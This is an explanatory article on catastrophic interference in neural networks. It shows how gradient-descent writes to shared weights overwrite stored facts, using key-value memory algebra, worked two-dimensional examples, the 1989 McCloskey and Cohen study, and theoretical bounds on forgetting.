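# How Learning New Facts by Gradient Descent Overwrites Old Ones

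## What does it mean for a weight matrix to store a fact?

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it has learned when it trains on something new. A network stores its knowledge in its weights, which are large tables of numbers (matrices) that turn inputs into outputs. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes those numbers in many small steps, each meant to lower the error on the current examples. Many facts depend on the same weights, so a step that improves the network's answer about one fact can make its answer about another wrong. Psychologists drew wide attention to the problem in 1989 and 1990, using networks that were tiny by present standards. It matters today to anyone who wants to add facts to a language model without losing the ones it already has.

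### Keys, values and the linear associative memory

A fact such as "Paris is in France" links a subject, Paris, to an answer, France. A network represents both as vectors, which are lists of numbers. The subject's vector is called the key, and the answer's vector is called the value. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) compares keys to a book's index, which helps a reader find a topic but holds none of the content, and values to the text on the page.

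The simplest store of such pairs is the linear associative memory, which goes back to the "correlation matrix memory" that Teuvo Kohonen described in 1972. To write a pair into it, one forms the outer product $v k^\top$, a matrix whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of the value times the $b$-th number of the key. The memory is the sum of these matrices over all $n$ pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^\top$$

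To read out an answer, one multiplies $W$ by a key. Each term then becomes a value times a single number, the inner product of two keys:

$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i^\top k_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(k_j^\top k_i)$$

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the first part signal and the remainder noise. If every key has length one, the signal is exactly the wanted value. The noise depends on the overlap between different keys, measured by their inner products. For keys of length one, the inner product is the same as the cosine similarity. If such keys are all orthogonal to one another, their overlap is zero and the memory returns every value without error.

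A two-dimensional example shows what happens when keys overlap. Suppose Paris has the key (1, 0) and Rome the key (0, 1), while France has the value (0, 1) and Italy the value (1, 0). Multiplying $W$ by the Paris key gives (0, 1), the value for France. If we store Rome under the key (0.6, 0.8) instead, its key still has length one, but its dot product with the Paris key is 0.6. Multiplying the new $W$ by the Paris key then gives (0.6, 1), which is France plus 0.6 times Italy. The error comes from Rome's pair, since the Paris pair hasn't changed.

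### Scores, loss and margin

A language model can tolerate some leakage because it chooses from a fixed list of possible outputs and does not need to recover the exact vector. Each candidate answer $j$ gets a score, $s_j = v_j^\top W k_i$, which measures how well the vector read out of the memory lines up with that candidate. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as retrieved when the correct answer outscores every competitor. Equivalently, the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus its strongest rival's score, must be positive.

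In the tilted example, France scores 1 and Italy 0.6, so the memory still returns France for Paris, with a margin of 0.4. Adding a third pair, Milan in Italy, with a key that overlaps the Paris key by 0.5, raises Italy's score for the Paris key to 1.1. The margin falls to −0.1, and the memory now returns Italy. Interference is the change that a write for one key causes in the output for another. Here it is large enough to change the answer, which makes it overwriting, even though the outer product for Paris and France is still one term of the sum.

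Training needs a smoother measure than right or wrong. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}},$$

and the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$ for the correct answer. With scores of 1 and 0, France gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With scores of 1 and 0.6 the probability drops to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.51. When there are only two candidates, the loss depends on the margin $m$ alone and equals $\log(1+e^{-m})$. It climbs steadily as interference eats into the margin, whereas accuracy stays perfect until the margin reaches zero and then collapses for that fact.

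Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) proved in *Birth of a Transformer* that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss produces a memory of this form when the input and output vectors are held fixed. The resulting matrix is a scaled copy of the starting matrix plus a weighted sum of outer products. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) found in *Factual recall in linear associative memories* that the best solution outperforms an unweighted sum by raising each correct answer's score just above the level that the strongest incorrect answers reach. Such a memory presumably has little margin to absorb disturbance from later writes.

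### Why keys overlap

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so a memory with no overlap between facts could hold only $d$ of them. Allowing small overlaps makes room for many more, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Bietti and colleagues note that the overlap between two such directions is on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. The leaks from many stored pairs also differ in sign, so they partly cancel.

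In a rough calculation by Barnfield and colleagues, with $n$ facts stored in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the correct answer scores about 1, and any one wrong answer typically scores about $\sqrt{n}/d$ above or below zero. For 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions that is 0.1, and the highest of the 10,000 wrong scores is roughly 0.43. The correct answer still scores highest, even with ten times as many facts as dimensions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of facts such a memory can hold grows roughly with $d^2$, the number of weights, provided that no two facts share an answer.

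Overlap also helps a network cope with questions in unfamiliar wording. Zhong and colleagues point out that a slightly altered key still retrieves something close to the right value. A memory with no overlap between similar inputs would lose this ability. But overlap also gives every stored pair some influence, usually small, on the answers to all the others.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value stores

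Language models are mostly transformers, networks that represent a text as a row of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and pass the row through many layers. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately and use two weight matrices:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\, f(W_1 x)$$

Here $f$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) treat each row of $W_1$ as a key and the matching column of $W_2$ as its value. An input activates each key according to how well the two match, and the layer's output is the sum of the values, weighted by those activations.

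"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, the researchers collected the 25 training fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a time range or fragments about television shows. The evidence about values was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token matched the token that followed the fragment that most activated its key up to 3.5% of the time. This rate is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%) but far below what a lookup table would give, and in the lower layers it was close to zero. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys in a layer at once, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every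 single value in it.

So a picture with one slot per fact fits poorly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed a more distributed one. Their key is the whole pattern of activity $f(W_1 x)$ at the last token of the subject's name, and they treat $W_2$ alone as a linear associative memory. They model $W_2$ as the matrix that minimizes the total squared error between $W_2 k_i$ and $v_i$ over all the stored pairs. This matrix equals the plain sum of outer products when the keys are orthogonal and have length one. To find where recall takes place, they added noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. This cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored parts of the original computation and measured the recovery. At the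 last token of the subject, restoring feed-forward outputs brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

This is good evidence that recall in GPT-2 XL uses feed-forward layers, but it does not show that facts are stored only there, since attention layers also have weight matrices. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can reach perfect recall on an artificial fact-learning task by storing facts mainly in either its attention weights or its feed-forward weights. Trained models also seem to differ in which layers they use for recall. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that models based on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, concentrate factual recall in their early attention layers. Saying that feed-forward layers store the facts is therefore a simplification, but a convenient one, because the arithmetic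 of overlapping keys is the same for any weight matrix that stores pairs.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Attention layers also have "keys" and "values", but in a different sense, since the model computes them afresh from the text it is processing. Zhong and colleagues describe them as a short-term memory that the model discards after responding, and the feed-forward weights as a long-term memory that normally stays fixed after training.

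Catastrophic interference is a change in a model's weights, so it affects every later conversation. If a chatbot instead loses track of a name that a user mentioned twenty pages earlier, the problem is how it handles its context. The conversation doesn't change its weights, so a new conversation starts from the same knowledge.

### The discovery of catastrophic interference

Whether old facts survive depends heavily on the order of training. Suppose a network has to learn two lists of facts. If the trainer mixes them, every round includes facts from both lists, so damage to any one fact raises the loss and later steps can repair it. If the lists come one after the other, the loss during the second list measures only errors on that list, so training does not correct damage to facts from the first.

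In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it had mastered them. They then trained it on the 17 sums that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within one to five passes through the new sums, the network's accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more passes it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the old sums right. At first, accuracy fell even on 1+2 and 2+1, which appear in both sets.

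McCloskey and Cohen also copied an experiment on people. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had asked volunteers to learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first adjectives gradually, and still remembered about half at a stage of training where the network had lost them almost completely. When McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists together, it learned all the pairs, so it could store them all. They tried more hidden units, different learning rates, longer practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

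Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found a similar result with a different task. He trained networks on items one after another, then tested whether the networks still recognised them. They quickly forgot well-learned items as new ones arrived. They also failed to get steadily better at telling studied items from unfamiliar ones, as a model of human memory should. He tried several variants, including a network that already held some memories before the experiment, but none removed either fault.

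Researchers had known that new learning would disturb old learning in a network with shared weights, but the scale of the disturbance surprised them. McCloskey and Cohen complained that earlier authors had described the interference "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided". Shared weights caused the forgetting, but they were also the main attraction of these networks, because they let a network generalise to new inputs and keep working when part of its input was missing or corrupted. In work from the early 1990s, French traced most of the damage to overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new items, which is another way of describing the leak between keys.

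The 1989 numbers may not apply to other networks. Both early studies scored recall as all or nothing, so a network with zero accuracy could still have retained some trace of the old sums. The networks were also small, and most began with no prior knowledge. French reports that when Ken McRae and Phil Hetherington first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, later learning in that domain caused no catastrophic interference. That result gives some hope for language models, which are trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone teaches them a new fact. But size and modern design have not solved the problem in general. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, describes deep networks as almost completely unable to learn one thing after another without losing the first.

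## Why does learning one new fact change the answers to old ones?

McCloskey and Cohen's network stopped answering old sums correctly because every correction for a new sum also changed weights that the old ones relied on. This effect is hard to trace from a weight to an answer in a network with several layers, but it can be derived in two lines of algebra for a linear associative memory. The result also applies, with some changes, to larger networks.

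### The delta rule

Suppose a memory $W$ already holds some facts, and we want it to return the value $v_{new}$ for the key $k_{new}$. At the moment it returns $W k_{new}$. The residual, $r = v_{new} - W k_{new}$, is the difference between the wanted output and the current one. If we measure the error as half the squared length of the residual, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

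$$\Delta W = \eta\, r\, k_{new}^\top$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is the delta rule, which goes back to Widrow and Hoff (1960), in *Adaptive Switching Circuits*. The write is an outer product, as in Kohonen's memory, but the residual takes the place of the value.

To see what the write does to an old fact, multiply it by that fact's key:

$$\Delta W\, k_{old} = \eta\, r\,(k_{new}^\top k_{old})$$

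The damage to an old fact is the product of two factors. The answer part, $\eta r$, is the same for every old fact and sets the direction and size of the change. The key overlap is a number that scales this change for each old fact. If the overlap is zero, the old answer doesn't change. The old fact's own value matters only to the extent that it already contributes to the output for the new key, so nothing in the step protects an old answer for being correct.

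### Two facts in two dimensions

A minimal example has two facts, each with a two-number key and a single-number value, so the memory is a pair of weights, $w$. The first fact has the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and the value 1. The second has the key $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the value −1. Both keys have length one, and their overlap is 0.6.

Storing the first fact in an empty memory gives $w = (1, 0)$. The memory already returns 0.6 for $k_2$, purely through leakage, so the residual for the second fact is −1.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves the weights by −0.16 times $k_2$, to (0.904, −0.128). The answer for $k_2$ improves from 0.6 to 0.44, while the answer for $k_1$ slips from 1 to 0.904. Each later step repeats this with a residual 10% smaller than the last, and together the steps approach a total of −1.6 times $k_2$. Training to completion therefore gives

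$$w = (1, 0) - 1.6\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.04,\ -1.28)$$

The memory now returns −1 for $k_2$, as it should, but only 0.04 for $k_1$. The output for $k_1$ fell from 1 by 0.96, which is the residual of 1.6 times the overlap of 0.6. If we only needed to tell 1 from −1, the sign would still be barely right. With an overlap above about 0.62, it would have flipped.

The memory had room for both facts, since the weights $w = (1, -2)$ return exactly 1 for $k_1$ and exactly −1 for $k_2$. The error on the first fact came from the direction of the updates. Every gradient step on the second fact is a multiple of $k_2$, so the weights can only move along one line, and $(1, -2)$ is not on it. To get there from $(1, 0)$, they would have to move at right angles to $k_1$.

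Gradient descent found the nearest solution for the second fact. It moved the weights a distance of 1.6, whereas (1, −2) is 2 away. Widrow and Lehr's *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* calls the idea behind the delta rule and several related algorithms the "minimal disturbance principle". In this example, the smallest change to the weights greatly changes a stored answer, while the slightly longer move to (1, −2) would have left it unchanged. But many other weights also fit the second fact, and choosing (1, −2) among them requires some information about $k_1$. A closed-form edit can use that information to reach (1, −2) in one step.

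Training on both facts together would also lead to (1, −2), the only point where their combined squared error is zero. This error is convex, so there is no other low point where training could get stuck. Bietti and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss is also convex when the input and output vectors are fixed, so gradient descent on the whole set of facts should come close to the best possible memory. Overwriting becomes a problem when the loss no longer includes the first fact.

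The first write is still part of the final weights, which equal $k_1 - 1.6k_2$. Gershman and colleagues point out that, in this sense, a linear layer trained by gradient descent retains information about every training input. However, the layer stores only the sum, (0.04, −1.28), and the terms that went into it can't be determined from the sum alone.

### Adding without checking

Kohonen's original rule adds $v k^\top$ whatever the memory already contains. Applied to the second fact, it gives weights of (0.4, −0.8).

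| Stage | Weights | Answer for $k_1$ (wanted: 1) | Answer for $k_2$ (wanted: −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second fact added by Kohonen's rule | (0.4, −0.8) | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Second fact trained to completion by the delta rule | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | −1 |
| Weights that store both facts | (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |

The additive write does less harm to the first fact, but it also leaves the second one well short of its target. The delta rule has to cancel the 0.6 that the first fact contributed as well as write −1, and this larger update also changes the answer for $k_1$ more. If the second fact's value had been 1, the residual would have been only 0.4, and the delta rule would have shifted the answer for $k_1$ by 0.24, against 0.6 for the additive rule. So the delta rule does more damage than plain addition when a new fact contradicts what the memory already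 returns for its key, and less when the two roughly agree.

Hu (2026), in *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers*, shows that the additive rule is also a gradient step, but on a different loss, $-v^\top W k$. This loss keeps falling as the output grows in the direction of the value, so it never reaches a minimum that would mark the pair as stored. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, give a simple example in which the additive rule stores the same pair twice under a key of length one, and the memory returns $2v$. The delta rule changes nothing the second time, because the residual is zero.

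The order of the facts matters only for the delta rule, because additive writes give the same total in any order. If the delta rule learns $k_2$ first and $k_1$ second, it ends at (1, −0.8), which returns 1 for $k_1$ and −0.04 for $k_2$. In either order, it returns the later fact correctly and the earlier one with an error.

### The same step with cross-entropy

Language models learn facts by lowering the cross-entropy loss instead. For each candidate answer, the gradient with respect to its score is the probability the model gives it, minus one if it is the correct answer. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, work out what this means for a linear memory with fixed keys:

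$$\Delta W = \eta\,(v_{new} - \bar v)\,k_{new}^\top, \qquad \bar v = \sum_j p_j v_j$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities that the model currently assigns to them for the new key. The difference $v_{new} - \bar v$ plays the part of the residual. It is large when the model is confidently wrong and shrinks towards zero as the model learns the new answer. The score of candidate $j$ for an old key then changes by

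$$\Delta s_j = \eta\, v_j^\top (v_{new} - \bar v)\,(k_{new}^\top k_{old})$$

which again is an answer part times the key overlap.

Kaplan and colleagues illustrate this with Bergadena, a made-up city whose name combines Bergamo and Pasadena. Suppose a model learns that Bergadena is in Greece. The write adds the vector for Greece and subtracts the average of the model's current predictions. If the model had predicted Italy because the name sounds Italian, Italy makes up much of the average being subtracted. Milan has a similar key, so its score for Greece rises and its score for Italy falls. Teaching the model that a place called "Loc_fcfb46ee" is in Greece makes a similar change, but it affects Milan much less because the keys overlap less.

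Suppose the memory stores the fact that Paris is in France, with (1, 0) as the key for Paris, and with France as (0, 1) and Italy as (1, 0). We now train it on the fact that Turin, whose key is (0.6, 0.8), is in Italy. At first the memory gives Turin a score of 0.6 for France and 0 for Italy, so the probability of France is 0.65. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers Turin's score for France by 0.65 and raises its score for Italy by 0.65. Turin's score is now 0.69 higher for Italy than for France. Paris's scores change by 60% as much, so its margin for France over Italy drops from 1 to 0.23.

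If training stopped here, the memory would have both facts right. But the probability of France for Turin is still 0.33, so the loss is above zero and the next step changes the weights in the same direction. Paris's margin falls by another 0.40, to −0.18, and the memory now answers Italy for Paris. With squared error, the writes would stop once the output reached its target. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps making smaller and smaller writes after the new answer ranks first, and these can change the answers to old facts with small margins.

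### When the keys move

This analysis assumes that the keys are fixed and that only a single linear layer learns. Under those assumptions, the formulas give the exact change in the outputs for a step of any size. Step size still affects whether the error shrinks, because, as Hu notes, each step of the delta rule multiplies the residual by $1 - \eta\lVert k\rVert^2$. A step that is too large overshoots, and a very large one makes the error grow. Kaplan and colleagues also rely on a small learning rate when they add up the effects of many new facts as if each write left the others unchanged.

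Ordinary fine-tuning updates every layer, and the keys that one layer reads are the outputs of earlier layers. Consider a network with two linear layers, which turns a key $k$ into a hidden state $h = W_1 k$ and then into an output $W_2 h$. When both layers take a small squared-error step on a new fact, the output for an old fact changes by approximately

$$\eta\, r\,(h_{new}^\top h_{old}) + \eta\, W_2 W_2^\top r\,(k_{new}^\top k_{old})$$

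The first term is the familiar formula, with hidden states as the keys. The second appears because updating $W_1$ changes the old fact's hidden state. The model can therefore lose an old fact even if $W_2$ doesn't change, because the key used to look it up has changed.

The second term can affect facts that seem unrelated to the new one. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) models every key as a mixture of a component that all facts share and a component of its own. Real keys plausibly have such a shared component when the questions follow one template, such as "The hometown of [name] is". In high dimensions the individual components are nearly orthogonal, so any two keys overlap by roughly the strength of the shared component, however different their subjects are. If the new facts also push in similar directions, because their answers are all of one kind,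 the first layer moves every old hidden state the same way. This movement, which the paper calls a common shift, leaves the old facts in much the same positions relative to one another, whereas movements that differ from fact to fact rearrange them. But transformers rescale their hidden states to a standard size, so a large common shift shrinks the part of each state that identifies the individual fact.

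Kaplan and colleagues measured how far old keys move in practice. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on 10,000 invented places and tracked its internal representations of real entities that were not in the training data. They measured movement as one minus the cosine similarity, at layer 14 of 28. Within the first pass through the data, these representations moved by about 5%, whether the invented places had realistic names or random identifiers. The movement then stayed at about 5% for random identifiers but rose to about 11% for realistic names. The old representations also moved relative to one another, so a common shift can't fully explain the movement. Treating keys as fixed is evidently an approximation, and it is less accurate when the new names resemble old ones.

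There is a version of the formula for networks of any depth, which Ren and Sutherland introduced in 2024. As *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents it, a small step on a new example changes the log-probabilities for an old input by approximately

$$-\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the error on the new example, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. $\mathcal{K}$ replaces key overlap and compares how the two inputs' scores would respond to small changes in all the network's weights. It is large when the same weight changes would move both inputs' scores. For a single linear layer with fixed keys, $\mathcal{K}$ is the key overlap times the inner products of the answer vectors.

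$\mathcal{K}$ can change during training, which limits how far ahead the formula can predict. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found it relatively stable in an experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that it stays nearly fixed in sufficiently wide networks with suitable starting weights and small learning rates. For the fine-tuning of language models, Ren and Sutherland confirmed the weaker claim that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. Overlap measured before training should therefore rank old facts by risk better than it predicts how much each will lose, which is all that Kaplan and colleagues claim for their own account.

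### Replacing an answer on purpose

Sometimes a new fact should replace the old answer. When a company appoints a new chief executive, a model that learns the new name should stop giving the old one. The new fact has the same key as the old one, so for a key of length one the overlap is 1, and a single delta-rule step with a learning rate of 1 replaces the old value completely. Irie and Gershman describe the rule as looking up the value stored under the key, removing it and putting the new one in its place. The additive rule would leave the sum of both names, with equal weight on each.

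*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) describes models with a small memory that the network rewrites as it reads a text. It adopted a form of the delta rule for updating this memory because the earlier additive rule made it hard to correct a pair once stored. According to Irie and Gershman, the delta rule has consistently outperformed the additive rule on tasks that include language modelling and game playing.

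Revision works well only if the second write uses nearly the same key as the first. Hu simulated this by storing an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of a single 128-dimensional key, with 1,000 trials at each noise level. The score was the output's cosine similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The delta rule averaged 0.999 with no noise and 0.738 with noise of 0.05 per dimension. At 0.20, where two noisy copies overlap by only about 0.16, it averaged 0.128. The additive rule stayed within 0.001 of zero at every noise level.

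A high overlap between keys therefore helps a correction carry over to other phrasings of the same question, but it can also overwrite a neighbouring fact. Two ways of asking who runs a company might have keys that overlap by 0.6, and so might questions about two similar companies. In both cases gradient descent passes on 60% of the change, although the new name should carry over only in the first.

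## How does the damage add up over many new facts?

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model hundreds or thousands of facts, and each write adds part of its correction to the model's output for every stored fact with an overlapping key. These errors might cancel, add up or disappear as training continues. For a linear memory, we can calculate the outcome exactly, and it depends largely on whether training ever returns to the old facts.

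### Each fit is a projection

Take again the memory with two weights, in which $k_1 = (1, 0)$ should return 1 and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ should return −1. The weights that get the first fact right form a line in the plane, and so do the weights that get the second one right. The lines cross at $w^\star = (1, -2)$. Training on one fact until its residual is zero moves the weights to the nearest point on that fact's line, which is an orthogonal projection. For a key $k$ of length one, the distance still to go changes by

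$$w_{after} - w^\star = (I - k k^\top)(w_{before} - w^\star)$$

The matrix $I - kk^\top$ removes the part of the error that lies along $k$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Doing this for one equation after another is the Kaczmarz method, a 1937 procedure for solving systems of linear equations. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to study forgetting.

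In the example, one pass through the two facts ended at (0.04, −1.28) and almost erased the first answer. If training returns to the first fact, the residual is 0.96 and the weights move to (1, −1.28). Training on the second fact again moves them to (0.65, −1.74).

| Completed cycles | Weights | Answer for $k_1$ (wanted: 1) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.04, −1.28) | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 2 | (0.65, −1.74) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
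| 3 | (0.88, −1.91) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 4 | (0.96, −1.97) | 0.96 | 0.04 |

Each switch from one fact to the other multiplies the weights' distance from (1, −2) by the overlap, 0.6. A cycle has two switches, so it multiplies the distance by 0.36, and the weights converge to (1, −2), where both facts are right. The update rule is the same as in the first pass. If training never returns to the first fact, the weights stay as they are in the first row of the table.

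Repair is slow when keys are very similar. With an overlap of 0.99, each cycle removes only 2% of the error, so halving the error takes about 35 cycles.

### Forgetting over a sequence

Evron and colleagues' setting is more general. A model with $d$ weights learns a sequence of tasks, where a task is a batch of one or more examples, and it trains on each batch until it fits perfectly before moving on. It has no access to earlier batches. (A memory that returns a vector amounts to several such models side by side, all with the same keys.) The analysis assumes that some single set of weights fits every task. The smallest such set, $w^\star$, has length at most one, and the data are scaled so that no batch can stretch a vector. Forgetting after $k$ fits is the average squared error of the final weights on everything seen so far:

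$$F(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k} \lVert X_t w_k - y_t \rVert^2$$

Here $X_t$ holds the keys of the batch fitted at step $t$, and $y_t$ holds the batch's answers. With this scaling, $F$ lies between 0 and 1. Evron and colleagues call forgetting catastrophic for a given order of tasks if its worst case does not shrink to zero as $k$ grows.

For two facts with overlap $\rho$, each learned once, the worst-case forgetting is $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2(1-\rho^2)$. It is zero when the keys are orthogonal or identical, and it peaks at 1/8 when the overlap is about 0.71. After ten cycles, forgetting is greatest at an overlap of about 0.97, because repeated training has already corrected less similar pairs, but it is still below 0.01.

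Very similar keys do little harm after a single pass because we assume that $w^\star$ is short. Short weights can't give very different answers to nearly identical keys, so similar keys must have similar answers and the residual is small. Facts often break this rule. For example, two cities with similar names can be in different countries. If we fix the answers at 1 and −1 instead, a single pass leaves an error of $\rho(1+\rho)$ on the earlier fact, which is 0.24 for an overlap of 0.2, 0.96 for 0.6 and 1.71 for 0.9. This error keeps growing as the overlap approaches 1, and so does the squared length of $w^\star$, which equals $2/(1-\rho)$.

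### A single pass, a cycle and a shuffle

The distance to $w^\star$ never grows in this procedure, since projections can't lengthen a vector, but the error on an individual fact can grow. Suppose 91 facts in two dimensions have keys that point one degree apart, from 0° to 90°. Let $w^\star$ have length one and be at right angles to the first key, so that the first answer should be 0. The weights start at zero, so the memory already gives this answer. Each later fit shortens the error vector $w - w^\star$ by only 0.015% but also turns it by one degree. At the end, the error vector still has 98.6% of its original length and lies along the first key, so the memory's answer for that key is off by 0.986.

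Evron and colleagues built their worst case on this idea. Consecutive tasks are similar, which keeps the weights far from $w^\star$. Most tasks are also close to the first one and nearly at right angles to the last. After one pass through $k$ such tasks, forgetting is within a constant times $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its maximum, 1.

Unrelated keys lead to a gentler kind of loss. If $M$ new facts with random keys of length one each get a full fit, the old fact's own write still contributes, on average, a fraction

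$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{d}\right)^{M}$$

of its value to the output for the old key, because each projection removes on average $1/d$ of it. In 1,000 dimensions, 37% is left after 1,000 new facts and 0.7% after 5,000. Leakage from the newer facts makes up the rest of the output.

Returning to the tasks in a fixed cycle rules out catastrophic forgetting. For $T$ tasks, with $k$ counting individual fits, Evron and colleagues proved that after more than $T$ full cycles the worst-case forgetting is at most

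$$T^2 \min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\ \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

They also showed that forgetting is at least $T^2/(24ek)$ for some collections of tasks. The upper bound guarantees eventual recovery, but it is informative only once it drops below 1, the largest possible amount of forgetting. For ten facts in a high-dimensional memory, that takes 10,000 fits, or 1,000 cycles. A later bound of $T^3/k$ by Kong and colleagues reaches that point after 100 cycles.

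Tasks are forgotten less when they come in random order than in a fixed cycle. If every step picks a task at random, the expected forgetting is at most $9d/k$, however many tasks there are. A fixed cycle can keep repeating an unlucky sequence, such as keys that are each rotated one degree from the last, while a random order breaks it up. Evron and colleagues compared the two orders on 128 single-example tasks in two dimensions, chosen to be as bad as possible for the cycle, and the random order caused less forgetting.

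The dependence on $d$ was a weakness because modern networks have enormous numbers of weights. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) removed this dependence by proving that fitting a whole task is the same as taking one stochastic gradient step, with a particular step size, on a modified loss. Results about stochastic gradient descent therefore apply to forgetting, and they give a bound that falls as $1/\sqrt[4]{k}$ in any number of dimensions. A similar bound holds when each task appears only once, in random order.

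According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026), Dereziński and Dong have since improved the rate, first to $k^{-3/4}$ and then, in 2026, to $1/k$, which is the best possible. Schliserman and Koren extended the $1/k$ rate to larger step sizes, so it now covers any constant step size below twice the one that fits a task completely. This brings the theory closer to ordinary training, which takes small steps on each example and rarely fits one completely before moving on. The bound is inversely proportional to the step size, so smaller steps take longer to reach the same guarantee.

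The result for tasks that appear once is consistent with the two-key example, in which one pass nearly erased a fact, because these bounds all grow with the squared length of $w^\star$. Suppose $n$ facts have linearly independent keys of length one and answers chosen at random from 1 and −1. The squared length of $w^\star$ is then at least $n$ on average, because the answers have no common pattern that a shorter $w^\star$ could fit. Even the best rate gives a bound of about $n/k$, ignoring constants. This is 1 after one pass, the same as the squared error of an empty memory, and 0.1 after ten passes, so the guarantee for arbitrary facts comes from repetition. If the tasks have a common underlying rule, such as recognising pedestrians in one country after another (Evron and colleagues' own example), $w^\star$ can stay short however many tasks there are, and random order then gives a useful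 guarantee without repetition.

### When extra parameters help

A bigger model has more directions in which to keep facts apart, so it might forget less. Goldfarb and Hand (2025) proved that this happens under certain conditions in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*. In their setup, $h$ hidden factors determine both the answer and the $p$ features the learner sees, which also contain noise. The learner fits $n$ examples of task A and then $n$ examples of task B. Task B has the same answers, but a random rotation scrambles all its features. Their result concerns how well the final weights do on new examples of task A.

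Measured as a fraction of the error made by always answering zero, the error on task A satisfies, with high probability,

$$\text{after A:}\ \ 72\sqrt{\tfrac{h}{n}} + 18\,\tfrac{n}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{after A and B:}\ \ 72\sqrt{\tfrac{h}{n}} + 96\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{p}}$$

These are upper limits, and they hold when $n$ is at least $h$, $p$ is at least $20n$ and the noise is not too strong. Only the last term of each depends on $p$. As the number of features grows with everything else fixed, the extra error that task B causes goes to zero, but the error on task A itself does not, because it also depends on having enough examples.

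The constants are far too large to use for planning. With 20 hidden factors, the second limit falls below 1 only with more than 100,000 examples and more than 15 billion features. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) found the effect in simulations with far fewer of both. With 20 factors, 100 examples and up to 2,000 features, the gap between the two errors shrank as features were added. Goldfarb and Hand also trained networks with two hidden layers on ten versions of MNIST, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Widening the layers from 400 units to 3,600 achieved a significant part of the accuracy gain from specialised methods against forgetting.

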